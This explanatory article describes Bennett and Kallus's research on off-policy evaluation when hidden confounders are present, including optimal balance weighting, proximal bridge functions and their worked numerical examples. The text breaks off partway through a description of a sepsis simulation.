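# Andrew Bennett and Nathan Kallus on evaluating policies when part of the state is unobserved

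## Judging a new policy from records that leave out part of the state

Andrew Bennett and Nathan Kallus are machine learning researchers who began working together at Cornell University. Bennett completed a doctorate there under Kallus in 2023, then moved to Morgan Stanley. Kallus is an associate professor at Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus, and a research director at Netflix, according to Stanford Data Science's *Nathan Kallus* page.

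Bennett and Kallus study off-policy evaluation, the problem of estimating the average reward of one decision rule from data that a different rule generated. The rule that chose the actions in the data is called the logging policy (or behavior policy), and the rule being evaluated is called the target policy (or evaluation policy). Off-policy evaluation is useful where trying out a new rule would be expensive or wrong. In *Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance* (2019), Bennett and Kallus mention medicine, education and public policy. Their main example in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is a rule for assigning each student a curriculum semester by semester. Experimenting with curricula that might set students back may be unethical, but records exist from semesters in which teachers made the assignments.

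A teacher can perceive aspects of a student's personality or aptitude that the records omit, and choose the curriculum accordingly. The same traits then affect the student's test scores. Such a trait is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the logged action and the outcome. If teachers give an easier curriculum mostly to students who would have scored low anyway, that curriculum looks worse in the data than it is. More data of the same kind do not help, because a larger sample only estimates the same wrong number more precisely. The first question is therefore one of identification, which is whether the distribution of the recorded data determines a policy's value.

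Standard methods model repeated decisions as a Markov decision process. At each of T steps, the system is in some state, the decision maker takes an action A, a reward R follows, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. These methods require the records to include the state. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the state S still affects rewards and transitions, but the records contain only a noisy observation O of it. In the version that Bennett and Kallus study, the logging policy could see S but the target policy cannot, which makes S a confounder.

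When the records contain everything that drove the logged actions, two methods are standard. Importance weighting averages the logged rewards after multiplying each by a weight ω, the probability that the target policy takes the logged action divided by the probability that the logging policy took it. Actions that the target policy takes more often than the logging policy did count for more, so the reweighted data resemble what the target policy would produce. The doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts rewards. It averages the model's predictions under the target policy, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged data. This second term corrects the model's predictions on average if the weights are correct, and averages out to zero if the model is correct, so only one of the two needs to be correct. If both are somewhat off, the error of the estimate depends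 on the product of their errors.

Both tools fail when there is a hidden confounder, because the probability in the denominator of ω then depends on an unrecorded variable. Bennett and Kallus first addressed this in 2019 by choosing weights using a known model of the hidden factors. Most of their later work builds on proximal causal inference, which doesn't need such a model. This approach is easiest to understand for a single decision.

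### Two proxies in place of the confounder

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden confounder U. Adjusting for a yes-or-no proxy as if it were U generally reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that two proxies of the right kinds can remove it entirely, even when nobody knows how accurately either measures U. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, added a second way to identify the same effect and an estimator that combines the two.

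Schott (2026), in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*, illustrates the idea with influenza vaccination. The action is vaccination, the outcome is hospitalization for an infectious respiratory disease, and the hidden confounder is health awareness, which affects both. The action-side proxy Z is the number of cancer screenings a person has had, and the outcome-side proxy W is whether the person has suffered traumatic injuries. Health awareness influences both proxies, but cancer screenings do not prevent influenza and vaccination does not prevent injuries.

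The formal conditions put this common sense into the language of independence:

- Given U and the action, Z carries no further information about the reward.
- Given U, W carries no information about Z or about the action.
- Given U, the choice of action is unrelated to how the person would fare under either action, and each action has some chance of occurring.

If the analyst has also measured background variables such as age, the conditions and the equations below need to hold only among people of the same age.

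Take the target policy "treat everyone", and write A=1 for treatment. The method looks for two bridge functions. A bridge function is a function of a proxy whose average, given the hidden confounder, equals a quantity that depends on that confounder. The outcome bridge h does this for the mean reward, and the action bridge q does it for the importance weight:

E( h(W) | U ) = E( R | U, A=1 )

E( q(Z) | U, A=1 ) = 1 / P( A=1 | U )

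Nobody can solve these as they stand, because U appears in both. But under the conditions above, the same functions also satisfy two equations that involve only recorded variables:

E( h(W) | Z, A=1 ) = E( R | Z, A=1 )

E( q(Z) | W, A=1 ) = 1 / P( A=1 | W )

The remaining step is to show that a solution of the recorded equations also solves the hidden ones. Treated people who share one value of Z are a mixture of people with different values of U. By the first condition, their mean reward is the average of E( R | U, A=1 ) over that mixture, and by the second, their mean h(W) is the average of E( h(W) | U ) over the same mixture. So if h solves the recorded equations, the difference between these two expectations must average to zero over the mixture for every value of Z. If the mixtures differ enough across values of Z, this can happen only when the difference is zero at every U. Statisticians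 call this requirement on the mixtures completeness. With categorical variables, it implies that Z has at least as many categories as U. Since h then solves the hidden equations, averaging h(W) over the whole population gives the value of treating everyone.

The argument for q is the same with the proxies swapped. By Bayes' rule, 1/P( A=1 | W ) is the average of 1/P( A=1 | U ) among treated people with that value of W, so q(Z) can replace the weight one would have used if the records had included U. Here W must vary enough with U. The equations may have more than one solution, but every solution gives the same policy value.

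### A worked example

Suppose half of all patients are severe cases (U=1), half are mild (U=0), and the records omit severity. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Under treatment, the mean reward is 0.5 for severe cases and 0.9 for mild ones, so treating everyone would give a mean reward of 0.70. The treated patients in the records average 0.58 because four in five of them are severe.

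Each proxy equals 1 with probability 0.75 in severe cases and 0.25 in mild ones. An analyst who adjusts for W alone takes the mean reward of treated patients at W=1 and at W=0, then weights each mean by the share of all patients with that value of W. This gives 0.60. The improvement is small because even among treated patients with W=0, 57% are severe cases.

With both proxies, the analyst can read the following off the records of the treated patients.

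| Treated patients | Z=1 | Z=0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.531 | 0.671 |
| Probability that W=1 | 0.712 | 0.536 |

The equation for h must hold in each column:

0.712 h(1) + 0.288 h(0) = 0.531

0.536 h(1) + 0.464 h(0) = 0.671

The solution is h(1) = 0.3 and h(0) = 1.1. Since W equals 1 for half of all patients, the average of h(W) is 0.70, which is the right answer. Someone who could see U could confirm that h(W) also has the right average within each group, which is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.5 among severe cases and 0.9 among mild cases. The value of h(0) serves only to make these averages correct. It is not a forecast for a patient with W = 0, and it is larger than the mean reward of any group of patients.

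For the action bridge, the records give a treatment probability of 0.65 at W=1 and 0.35 at W=0, and solving the two equations yields q(0) = 6.875 and q(1) = −0.625. If the records included severity, the importance weights would be 1.25 for severe cases and 5 for mild ones, and q(Z) averages to exactly these weights in the two groups. But q(1) is negative, which a ratio of probabilities can never be. The method is extrapolating here. Treated patients with Z=0 are less often severe than those with Z=1, but most of them are still severe, so the true value of 0.70 lies outside the range from 0.531 to 0.671 that the records contain. For proxies with two values, the formula of Miao and colleagues shows this extrapolation as 1.203 × 0.671 − 0.203 × 0.531 = 0.70.

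Cui and colleagues combine the bridges in a doubly robust estimator, which adds the average of h(W) over everyone to the average of q(Z) × (R − h(W)), with untreated patients counting as zero in the second average. In the example, the estimator still gives 0.70 when h is wrongly set to a constant 0.58, as long as q is right. It also gives 0.70 with any q if h is right.

### The cost of a weak proxy

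If W is less informative, equaling 1 with probability 0.55 in severe cases and 0.45 in mild ones, the bridge becomes h(0) = 2.7 and h(1) = −1.3. Its average is still 0.70, so the weaker proxy does not bias the result with unlimited data, but it makes an estimate from limited data much more sensitive to sampling error. This is because the solution for h divides by the difference in the probability that W=1 between treated patients with Z=1 and those with Z=0, and that difference has fallen from 17.6 percentage points to 3.5. If the sample puts the probability at Z=0 one point too high, the estimated value moves from 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.71 under the original proxy. If the sample were off by the full 3.5 points, the two equations would contradict each other.

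Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, measure the strength of a pair of proxies by the smallest singular value of the matrix that links them among the treated. This number is near zero when very different bridges fit the recorded averages almost equally well. In the example it falls from about 0.036 to about 0.008. They penalize large coefficients, which stabilizes the solution but introduces some bias. Because the estimator is doubly robust, its bias depends on the product of the two bridge errors. Wang and colleagues prove that the effect of weak proxies enters this product only once, whereas the usual bound counts it twice. In their simulation, the usual bound was roughly fifty times the true bias. Their guarantee allows proxy strength to decline as the sample grows, but only more slowly than one over the square root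 of the sample size.

The same problem is worse with continuous variables. The equation for h becomes an integral equation, and small errors in the estimated averages can produce arbitrarily large errors in h. Flexible machine learning methods for h and q typically require both errors to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Cui and colleagues doubt this is feasible in most practical settings with many covariates, so they prefer simple parametric models for the two bridges. Only one of the two models has to be correct.

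### When the proxies are in doubt

Proximal methods assume that the analyst has sorted the recorded variables correctly, instead of assuming that the records contain every confounder. The main objection is that this assumption is also hard to check. Part of it is testable because, as Miao and colleagues point out, whether Z and W are sufficiently related within each treatment group involves only recorded variables. But the independence conditions involve the unrecorded U, so analysts have to justify them with knowledge of how the data arose, such as the medical knowledge that cancer screening does not prevent flu.

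A mistake in choosing the proxies can go unnoticed. Suppose that in the example Z has a small direct benefit, adding 0.05 to the reward of treated patients with Z=1. The true value of treating everyone rises to 0.725. The two equations still have an ordinary solution, but the estimate it gives falls to 0.69 because patients with Z=1 enter with a negative weight. Automating the choice of proxies does not solve this problem. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, train neural networks to extract Z and W from a pool of covariates, and they acknowledge that their training objectives cannot verify the conditions, since U is unobserved.

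Analysts who doubt the proxies can bound the policy's value under an assumed limit on confounding, instead of estimating a single number. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, use a common form of this limit. They divide the odds that the logging policy chose an action given U by the odds without knowledge of U, and assume the ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ, where Γ=1 means no confounding. In the example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe cases, 1 to 4 for mild cases and even overall, so Γ is 4.

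An analyst with no proxies who assumes Γ=4 knows that every weight on a treated patient lies between 1.25 and 5, and that these weights average 2 because doctors treated half of the patients. If rewards are either 0 or 1, putting the largest weights on the failures gives a value of 0.36, and putting them on the successes gives 0.74. This interval is wide, but it contains the true value, 0.70. Assuming Γ=2 gives a narrower interval, from 0.435 to 0.685, which misses the true value. The analyst cannot tell from the records which Γ is right, but can vary it and report how quickly the recommendation changes as the hidden bias grows, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

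Much of the research on bounds tries to make them sharp, meaning as narrow as the data and the assumed limit allow. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does this for single decisions, with estimators that work even when estimates of the logging probabilities converge slowly. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, keeping a proxy but putting no further restriction on how it mismeasures the underlying variable. It derives one set of bounds with the proxy on the action side and another with the proxy on the outcome side, then combines them.

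Kallus has also worked on this alternative, deriving bounds with Zhou in 2020 for repeated decisions in which the confounder is drawn afresh at each step. Kausik and colleagues show that repetition makes bounding harder. They give two decision processes that generate identical records under their respective logging policies. Even when Γ exceeds 1 only by an amount proportional to a small ε, the values of the same target policy in the two processes differ by 2εT, where T is the number of decisions. No method can tell the processes apart, even with infinite data, so the unavoidable uncertainty grows in proportion to T. This is a strong reason to want proxies that work over many decisions, which Bennett and Kallus set out to provide in 2021.

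## 2019 and 2020: reweighting the data when a model of the hidden factors is known

Before they turned to bridge functions, Bennett and Kallus tried to repair importance weighting. Their 2019 NeurIPS paper on optimal balance deals with single decisions. The records contain covariates X, an action A and a reward R, but not the confounder U. X contains noisy measurements of U, as school grades and IQ tests are noisy measurements of intelligence. Given U, the covariates give no further information about the reward. The target policy chooses actions based only on X.

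The analyst does not have to sort the covariates into action-side and outcome-side proxies, or model how U affects the reward. But the method assumes that the analyst already knows the distribution of U given X and A, or has an estimate whose error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records. In the earlier example of severe and mild cases, the analyst would need to know that 92% of treated patients with Z=1 are severe, and 57% of those with Z=0. This is a strong assumption, because nobody recorded U and the analyst cannot check predictions of it against true values. The distribution has to come from a latent variable model, such as a Gaussian mixture, and different latent models can fit the same records equally well. Bennett and Kallus leave fitting such models to other research.

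### Why the usual formula for the weights fails

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the correct importance weights depend on the rewards when there is hidden confounding. Without hidden confounding, the standard weights are correct whatever the rewards are.

Without proxies, an analyst evaluating "treat everyone" in the example has to give all treated patients the same weight, because they look alike. Doctors treated half of the patients, so the usual weight is 2, which gives an estimate of 0.58. To reach the true value of 0.70, the weight would have to be 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.58) = 2.41. If the two mean rewards were swapped, so that treated severe cases averaged 0.9 and treated mild cases 0.5, the true value would still be 0.70, but the treated patients in the records would average 0.82 and the right weight would be 1.71. The right weight therefore depends on how the untreated patients would have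 fared under treatment, which is not recorded.

Bennett and Kallus conclude that no single set of weights is unbiased for every outcome function, meaning every way the mean reward could depend on U. This conclusion is true in the example without proxies but too strong in general. Their formula for the weights includes a free term that only has to average to zero over X, so one set of weights can work for every outcome function when X is informative enough. The action bridge is such a set. Its weights of −0.625 on treated patients with Z=1 and 6.875 on those with Z=0 give 0.70 both before and after the swap.

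An analyst who knows the latent model can find these weights without a second proxy. Among 1,000 patients, the treated group with Z=1 contains 300 severe and 25 mild cases, and the treated group with Z=0 contains 100 severe and 75 mild cases. The whole population has 500 of each. The weighted treated patients match the population if

300 ω(1) + 100 ω(0) = 500

25 ω(1) + 75 ω(0) = 500

and the solution is the pair of weights above. Statisticians call this matching balance. The rewards play no part in it.

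### Minimizing the worst case

With a continuous confounder and limited data, exact balance is usually out of reach, so Bennett and Kallus look for weights that come close. Their estimate is the average of ωᵢRᵢ over the n records. They consider its expected squared error given the recorded covariates and actions, and prove that this is at most 2J plus a term that shrinks like 1/n, where

J = [ (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ ( ωᵢ 1{Aᵢ=a} − π(a|Xᵢ) ) E( μₐ(U) | Xᵢ, Aᵢ ) ]² + (2σ²/n²) Σᵢ ωᵢ²

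Here μₐ(U) is the mean reward of action a given U, π is the target policy, 1{Aᵢ=a} equals 1 if record i has action a and 0 otherwise, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the rewards. The expression in square brackets is the imbalance between the weighted records and what the target policy would produce. Computing the expectation inside it requires the latent model. The last term penalizes large weights, which amplify noise.

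Nobody can compute J directly because μ is unknown. Bennett and Kallus therefore choose a class of functions that they assume contains μ, and select the weights that minimize the largest value of J over that class.

They then show that this worst case shrinks as the data grow. A minimax theorem lets them swap the minimum and maximum, so they only need to find good weights for each μ separately. For a given μ, they construct weights that make the imbalance exactly zero without becoming too large. The worst-case J then shrinks like 1/n. It follows that the error of the estimate shrinks like 1/√n (Theorem 3), a property called root-n consistency, so four times as much data halves the error. If the class does not contain μ but grows with the sample until it can approximate any continuous function, the estimate still converges, though without a guaranteed speed.

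Theorem 3 also needs X to be informative about U, which its listed conditions omit. If X were pure noise, a treated average of 0.58 would fit mean rewards of 0.5 for severe cases and 0.9 for mild ones, which give a value of 0.70. It would fit mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 equally well, and these give a value of 0.55. No weights could determine which value is right. The 2020 extension of the method adds the missing condition, that different outcome functions in the class must produce different data. This condition plays the same role as completeness does for bridge functions.

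For some classes the worst case has a simple form. A kernel K(u,u′) is a function that scores how similar two values of U are, and it defines a class of functions that vary smoothly with respect to that similarity. For such a class, the largest J is a quadratic function of the weights. Algorithm 1 computes and minimizes it as follows:

1. For each record, draw several values of U from the latent model, given that record's X and A.
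2. For each pair of records, average the kernel over all pairs of draws. The result is the expected similarity of the two hidden confounders.
3. Use these similarities to fill in the quadratic function, and add a penalty λ on the squared weights.
4. Solve for the weights that minimize it.

Many weighting methods also force the weights to be nonnegative and to average 1. Bennett and Kallus drop this constraint because their theory does not support it and it made their estimates worse. The example suggests why, since exact balance there requires a negative weight.

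### The 2019 simulation

Bennett and Kallus tested the method on simulated data with a one-dimensional confounder, ten covariates and two treatments. In the main version, the reward is a step function with values −3 and −6. They gave the algorithm the true latent model and averaged the results over 64 runs. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the error.

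| Method | n=200 | n=500 | n=1,000 | n=2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal balance, λ=0.2 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Optimal balance, λ=5 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Regression on X | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Regression on the latent model | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With λ=0.2, the error falls by a factor of three as the data grow tenfold, about the rate expected under root-n consistency. Standard inverse-propensity weighting, with treatment probabilities given X, barely improves. Its bias settles at 0.418 in runs with up to a million records.

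Regression on the latent model did far worse, although it used the same draws of U and its form was correct. Its error of 2.6 is nearly as large as the gap between the two possible rewards. Bennett and Kallus suggest that the draws of U for different patients overlap so much that a regression on a finite number of them cannot recover how the reward depends on U and gives a degenerate solution. The main practical argument for balancing is that it does not require this regression.

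Adding an outcome model to make the estimator doubly robust did not help. When the outcome model was the regression on X, the error at n=2,000 rose from 0.08 to 0.48. A likely reason is that the weights balance functions of U, while this model's predictions are functions of X, so the weighted correction does not cancel the model's errors.

All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the latent model was correct. NeurIPS accepted the paper by Bennett and Kallus, and the meta-review praised its theory but noted that reviewers wanted more real-world, high-dimensional data.

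### Sequences without an end

Bennett and Kallus worked with Lihong Li and Ali Mousavi, then at Google Research, to extend the method to decisions that repeat indefinitely. In this setting, the value of a policy is its average reward per step in the long run. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (2020) gives the example of an app that advises people with type 1 diabetes when to inject insulin. Existing records contain blood glucose levels and injection times but omit meals and exercise, which affect both.

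In their model, O is the recorded state, such as the glucose level. At each step, a new value of the hidden factor U is drawn independently of earlier ones and influences the action A, the reward and the next recorded state O′. Because U affects both A and O′, the triple (O, A, O′) can serve as a proxy for it. The analyst must know the distribution of U given this triple and how the logging policy responded to U.

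Ordinary importance weighting works badly over long sequences because it multiplies one ratio of probabilities for every decision. The variance of the product can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, a problem called the curse of horizon. Earlier work on fully recorded states had avoided it by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. Let d(O) be the share of time that the target policy spends in state O in the long run, divided by the share that the logging policy spends there. Bennett and colleagues show that, with hidden confounders of this kind, d satisfies

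d(O′) = E( d(O) β(O,A,O′) | O′ )

where β is the expected ratio of the two policies' action probabilities given the triple. The latent model is what makes β computable. The equation expresses that the time a policy spends in a state depends on how often it visits the states that lead there. Together with the requirement that d average 1 over the logged data, the equation determines d. To estimate d, Bennett and colleagues minimize the largest violation of the equation over a class of test functions.

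The second stage uses the 2019 balancing method, except that the weighted records must match the logged states after multiplication by d(O), so states that the target policy visits more often count more. This works because U is new at every step. If U persisted, the ratio would depend on U as well as on O.

The guarantee also requires more than the usual one for doubly robust estimators. The estimate converges if the errors in the latent model and in d shrink faster than n^(-1/4), but it is root-n consistent only if they shrink like n^(-1/2).

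The main experiment uses a small simulated game with three states and two actions. The confounder U is 0.1 in 30% of steps and 0.2 in the rest. From the starting state, the first action leads to a winning state with probability 0.7 + U and the second with probability 0.3 + U. Otherwise the player lands in a losing state. The next step returns the player to the start, with a reward of 10 + 20U after a win and −(10 + 20U) after a loss. The logging policy took the second action with probability 0.7 + U, and the target policy takes it with probability 0.1 + U. The average reward per step is therefore 3.51 for the target policy and 0.29 for the logging policy.

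Bennett and colleagues simulated sequences of 100 steps and repeated each test 50 times with the true latent model. The bias of their estimate approached zero as the number of sequences grew, while all four comparison methods converged to wrong values. Each comparison method received a value of U drawn from the latent model for every step, but the draws were made without using the observed reward, so they reproduced the link between U and the reward only weakly.

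The confounding in this game is mild. With unlimited data, an analyst who ignored U and used average action probabilities would get an estimate of about 3.31, 6% below the true value. The experiment therefore supports the theory but does not show how the method performs when confounding is severe. A second test on a 10-by-10 grid with four actions gave the same pattern, with a larger relative advantage for the new method.

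### A known model and confounders without memory

In the version published in 2021, Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that much of their theory rests on "strong and untestable assumptions," including that the analyst can obtain an accurate latent model. They need this assumption or a substitute, because having new confounders at every step is not enough to identify the policy's value. For that reason, Kallus and Zhou (2020) derived only bounds in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*.

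The other assumption is that no confounder depends on the one before it. Bennett and colleagues argue that without this assumption, an analyst would have to infer all the hidden values in a sequence jointly, which would probably be intractable. They also prove that small violations cause only small biases. In their simulations, the error rose gradually as they made each confounder depend more on the previous one or added noise to the latent model.

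This may be good enough for meals and exercise if they occur at roughly unrelated times. It does not cover the student whose teachers choose a curriculum each semester, because aptitude and personality persist from one semester to the next. A school is also unlikely to know the distribution of aptitude given its records. Bennett and Kallus removed both restrictions in 2021 by extending proxies and bridge functions to sequences of decisions.

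## 2021 to 2023: proximal reinforcement learning for a sequence of decisions

Bennett and Kallus posted *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* in 2021, and *Operations Research* published it online in 2023 and in print in 2024. They study a POMDP with T decisions, in which the hidden state S may persist from one step to the next and respond to the actions. As before, only the logging policy had access to S. They want to estimate the expected sum of the T rewards under the target policy, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

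### An earlier result for finite problems

In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2020), Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit had already shown that such records can determine the target policy's value when states and observations take finitely many values. In Bennett and Kallus's account of the result, the analyst forms a matrix for each step and action, containing the probability of each current observation given the previous observation and that action. If all these matrices are invertible, the analyst can use their inverses to get the weights needed to recover the expected rewards.

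The formula adds up one term for every possible sequence of observations and actions. Over three steps, there are 216 sequences with three possible observations and two possible actions, and about 1.5 trillion with 1,440 possible observations and eight possible actions.

Theorem 1 of Bennett and Kallus rewrites this sum as an average, which also makes sense for continuous data. But the average is over artificial data in which every step comes from an independently drawn record, so one student's first semester may be followed by another student's second. To estimate the reward at step 3 from 10,000 records, an analyst would have to average over 10,000³ combinations, or a trillion. Unlike doubly robust estimators, the formula is also sensitive to small errors in its fitted parts.

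### Solving the last decision first

Theorem 2 instead treats each step as a single-decision proximal problem. If the target policy chose a student's curriculum for the first of two semesters and a teacher chose it for the second, the second semester would be the kind of problem that bridge functions can solve, with hidden confounder S₂ and outcome R₂. Its solution gives the mean of R₂ when the target policy makes both choices. The first semester is another such problem, whose outcome is R₁ plus a score from the second semester's solution. Solving it gives the target policy's value over both semesters.

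In general, let πₜ be the action that the target policy would take at step t, and let 1{πₜ=Aₜ} equal 1 if the logged action agrees with it and 0 otherwise. Write P\*ₜ and E\*ₜ for probabilities and averages in a world where the target policy took the first t−1 actions and the logging policy took the rest. At each step, the bridge functions solve two equations for every action a:

E\*ₜ( qₜ(Zₜ,Aₜ) | Wₜ, Aₜ=a ) = 1 / P\*ₜ( Aₜ=a | Wₜ )

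E\*ₜ( hₜ(Wₜ,Aₜ) | Zₜ, Aₜ=a ) = E\*ₜ( 1{πₜ=Aₜ} Yₜ | Zₜ, Aₜ=a )

The outcome Yₜ stands for everything from step t onward. At the last step it is just the reward R at step T, and earlier outcomes follow from

Yₜ₋₁ = Rₜ₋₁ + γ [ Σₐ hₜ(Wₜ,a) + qₜ(Zₜ,Aₜ) ( 1{πₜ=Aₜ} Yₜ − hₜ(Wₜ,Aₜ) ) ]

The square brackets contain the doubly robust formula for a single decision. The sum over actions appears because hₜ(Wₜ,a) covers only the cases in which the target policy would choose a.

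Nobody has data from these imagined worlds. Logged sequences whose earlier actions all agree with the target policy can stand in for them, after multiplication by the weight

ωₜ = Πₛ₍ₛ﹤ₜ₎ 1{πₛ=Aₛ} qₛ(Zₛ,Aₛ)

where the product runs over the steps before t and ω₁ = 1. Substituting the outcomes into one another then shows that the target policy's value is the average, over the logged data, of

ψ = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ [ ωₜ₊₁ Rₜ + ωₜ Σₐ hₜ(Wₜ,a) − ωₜ qₜ(Zₜ,Aₜ) hₜ(Wₜ,Aₜ) ]

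The first term is importance weighting with qₜ in place of the unknown inverse probabilities, and the other two terms use the outcome bridge. Each ψ uses only one record, so the estimate is an average of n numbers.

The theorem assumes that both bridge functions exist for the hidden confounder, but it does not require the completeness condition from the single-decision case. The recorded equations may have several solutions. If a valid q exists, every h that solves its recorded equation has the same q-weighted average as the outcome, and that average is the target value.

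### Which proxies allow which policies

Given the confounder, the action-side proxy Z must be independent of the action that the target policy would choose, so which proxies are used limits which policies an analyst can evaluate. Bennett and Kallus offer three choices of proxies.

| Proxies | Z | W | The target policy may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and previous observation | Oₜ₋₁, optionally with Aₜ₋₁ and Rₜ₋₁ | Oₜ | Oₜ only |
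| Current observation and the one k steps earlier | Oₜ₋ₖ | Oₜ | Data from the k most recent steps |
| Two views of the current observation | One part of Oₜ | The other part of Oₜ | Everything recorded so far except the parts used as Z |

The first choice suits simple policies, such as a treatment rule that doctors can read and audit. It requires an observation O₀ from before the first decision.

The second is for policies with some memory, such as a robot that builds a map from several camera images. If k is large, the two observations may be only weakly related. This choice, as the paper lists it, also has a gap. The target policy's action now depends on older observations, so the quantity h must match varies with an older state as well as the current one. Given Sₜ, Oₜ provides no further information about that older state, so in general no function of Oₜ can match that quantity. Including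 the intervening records in both proxies, which the paper's framework permits, solves this.

The third choice requires two parts of the observation that are independent given the state. It allows the richest policies and suits cases where the old data include variables that the new policy will not use, since these can serve as Z. For example, a school may have given special tests only while collecting the data, or may consider it unethical to base decisions on certain characteristics.

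### When the observations are informative enough

For finite problems with the first choice of proxies, the existence of bridge functions depends on whether certain matrices have full rank. There must be at least as many possible observations as states, and every difference between states must affect the distribution of observations.

The smaller of the paper's two simulations has three states and three observations. With noise level ε, the observation is correct with probability 1−ε and otherwise is one of the two wrong values at random. At ε=0.2, the matrix of observation probabilities is invertible, with 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. If the outcome bridge h has to average 1 in the first state and 0 in the other two, its value is 1.286 for the first observation and −0.143 for the others. At ε=0.6, the diagonal is 0.4 and the other entries are 0.3, and the bridge values become 7,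 −3 and −3. At ε=2/3, every entry is 1/3, the observation is pure noise, and there is no solution. As with weak proxies for a single decision, the bridge values become large well before identification fails.

The action bridge also requires the previous observation to be informative about the current state. If the hidden part of the state were drawn afresh at every step, as the 2020 method assumes, the previous observation would carry no information about it. The first choice of proxies therefore relies on the hidden part persisting from step to step, which the 2020 method had to rule out.

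Whether this requirement holds also depends on the target policy. It can fail even when each action's matrix of transition probabilities is invertible, although Bennett and Kallus suggest that invertibility is enough for every target policy. Suppose two states are equally common, an observation of the state is correct 80% of the time, and one action keeps the state while the other switches it. Both transition matrices are invertible. If the target policy keeps the state when it appears to be state 1 and switches it when it appears to be state 2, then after one step the system is in state 1 with probability 0.8 whatever the first observation was, so that observation is useless as a proxy. A policy that steers everyone toward the same good state can cause this problem, and analysts would like to evaluate such policies.

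### Fitting the bridge functions

The bridge equations refer to the imagined worlds, but Bennett and Kallus prove that they are equivalent to conditions on the logged data:

E[ ωₜ ( g(Wₜ,Aₜ) qₜ(Zₜ,Aₜ) − Σₐ g(Wₜ,a) ) ] = 0 for every function g

E[ ωₜ f(Zₜ,Aₜ) ( hₜ(Wₜ,Aₜ) − 1{πₜ=Aₜ} Yₜ ) ] = 0 for every function f

The condition for qₜ involves only the q functions of earlier steps, through ωₜ. The condition for hₜ involves the h functions of later steps and the q functions of all other steps. The order of fitting follows from this:

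1. Fit q at step 1, then step 2, and so on to step T.
2. Fit h at step T, then step T−1, and so on back to step 1.

Each fit is a minimax problem, like the choice of weights in 2019. The goal is to find the bridge function that minimizes the largest violation over all test functions g or f. A penalty on the squared violations discourages test functions that only pick up noise, and further penalties keep the bridge and test functions smooth.

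The estimator also uses cross-fitting. The analyst divides the records into at least two groups, fits the bridges for each group using only the other groups' data, and then averages ψ over all records.

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value in large samples, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of ψ divided by √n, so ordinary confidence intervals can be used. The main condition is that certain products of errors shrink faster than 1/√n, which holds if every bridge error shrinks faster than n^(-1/4). Each product multiplies the error in q at one step by either the error in h at the same or a later step or the error in q at a different step. Accurate outcome bridges therefore don't guarantee the result, although they would for a single decision.

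Bennett and Kallus also prove that the estimator is semiparametrically efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator that works for every data distribution in a specified class has a smaller variance in large samples. The class contains distributions for which the bridge equations have exactly one solution, and near the true distribution it has no other restrictions. An estimator that used more of the POMDP's structure could have a smaller variance. When there are several valid bridge functions, the estimate still converges, but Bennett and Kallus describe efficiency in that case as an important open problem.

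### Variance over many decisions

An efficient estimator can still be very imprecise. According to the journal version, the variance should grow roughly with the square of the horizon if the largest values of the bridge functions stay of the same order as the horizon grows. This does not follow from the bound given there, which contains, for each step t, the product of the largest values of q₁ through qₜ. If each of these values is 2, the product is 2ᵗ.

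The variance itself can grow this fast. Suppose there is no confounding and the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, so that q is always 2. After t steps, one sequence in 2ᵗ still agrees with the target policy. Its weight is 2ᵗ and all other weights are zero, so the average squared weight is 2ᵗ, which is 8 after three decisions and about a million after twenty. The outcome bridge removes the predictable part of the rewards, but the large weights still multiply the remaining noise, so the method remains subject to the curse of horizon.

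### Two simulations with three decisions

Bennett and Kallus call their experiments a proof of concept, and both involve only three decisions. In the three-state problem, they evaluated three target policies at noise levels of 0 and 0.2, using 200 to 10,000 sequences and repeating each test 100 times. With noise, the proximal estimates approached the true values for all three policies. A standard model that treated observations as states approached the wrong value for two of them and happened to have little bias for the third. The estimator based on independently drawn steps generally did very poorly. The proximal estimates varied more than the standard model's, even without noise, when both methods were correct.

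The second experiment uses a simulator of sepsis treatment by Oberst and Sontag. At each step, a doctor decides whether to give each of three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation), so there are eight possible actions. The reward ranges from −10 to 1, and is 1 when all vital signs are safe and the patient is off treatment. To create confounding, Bennett and Kallus made the records show "not diabetic" for a random 25% of patients, whatever their true status. The logging policy had access to the full state and took the best action 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

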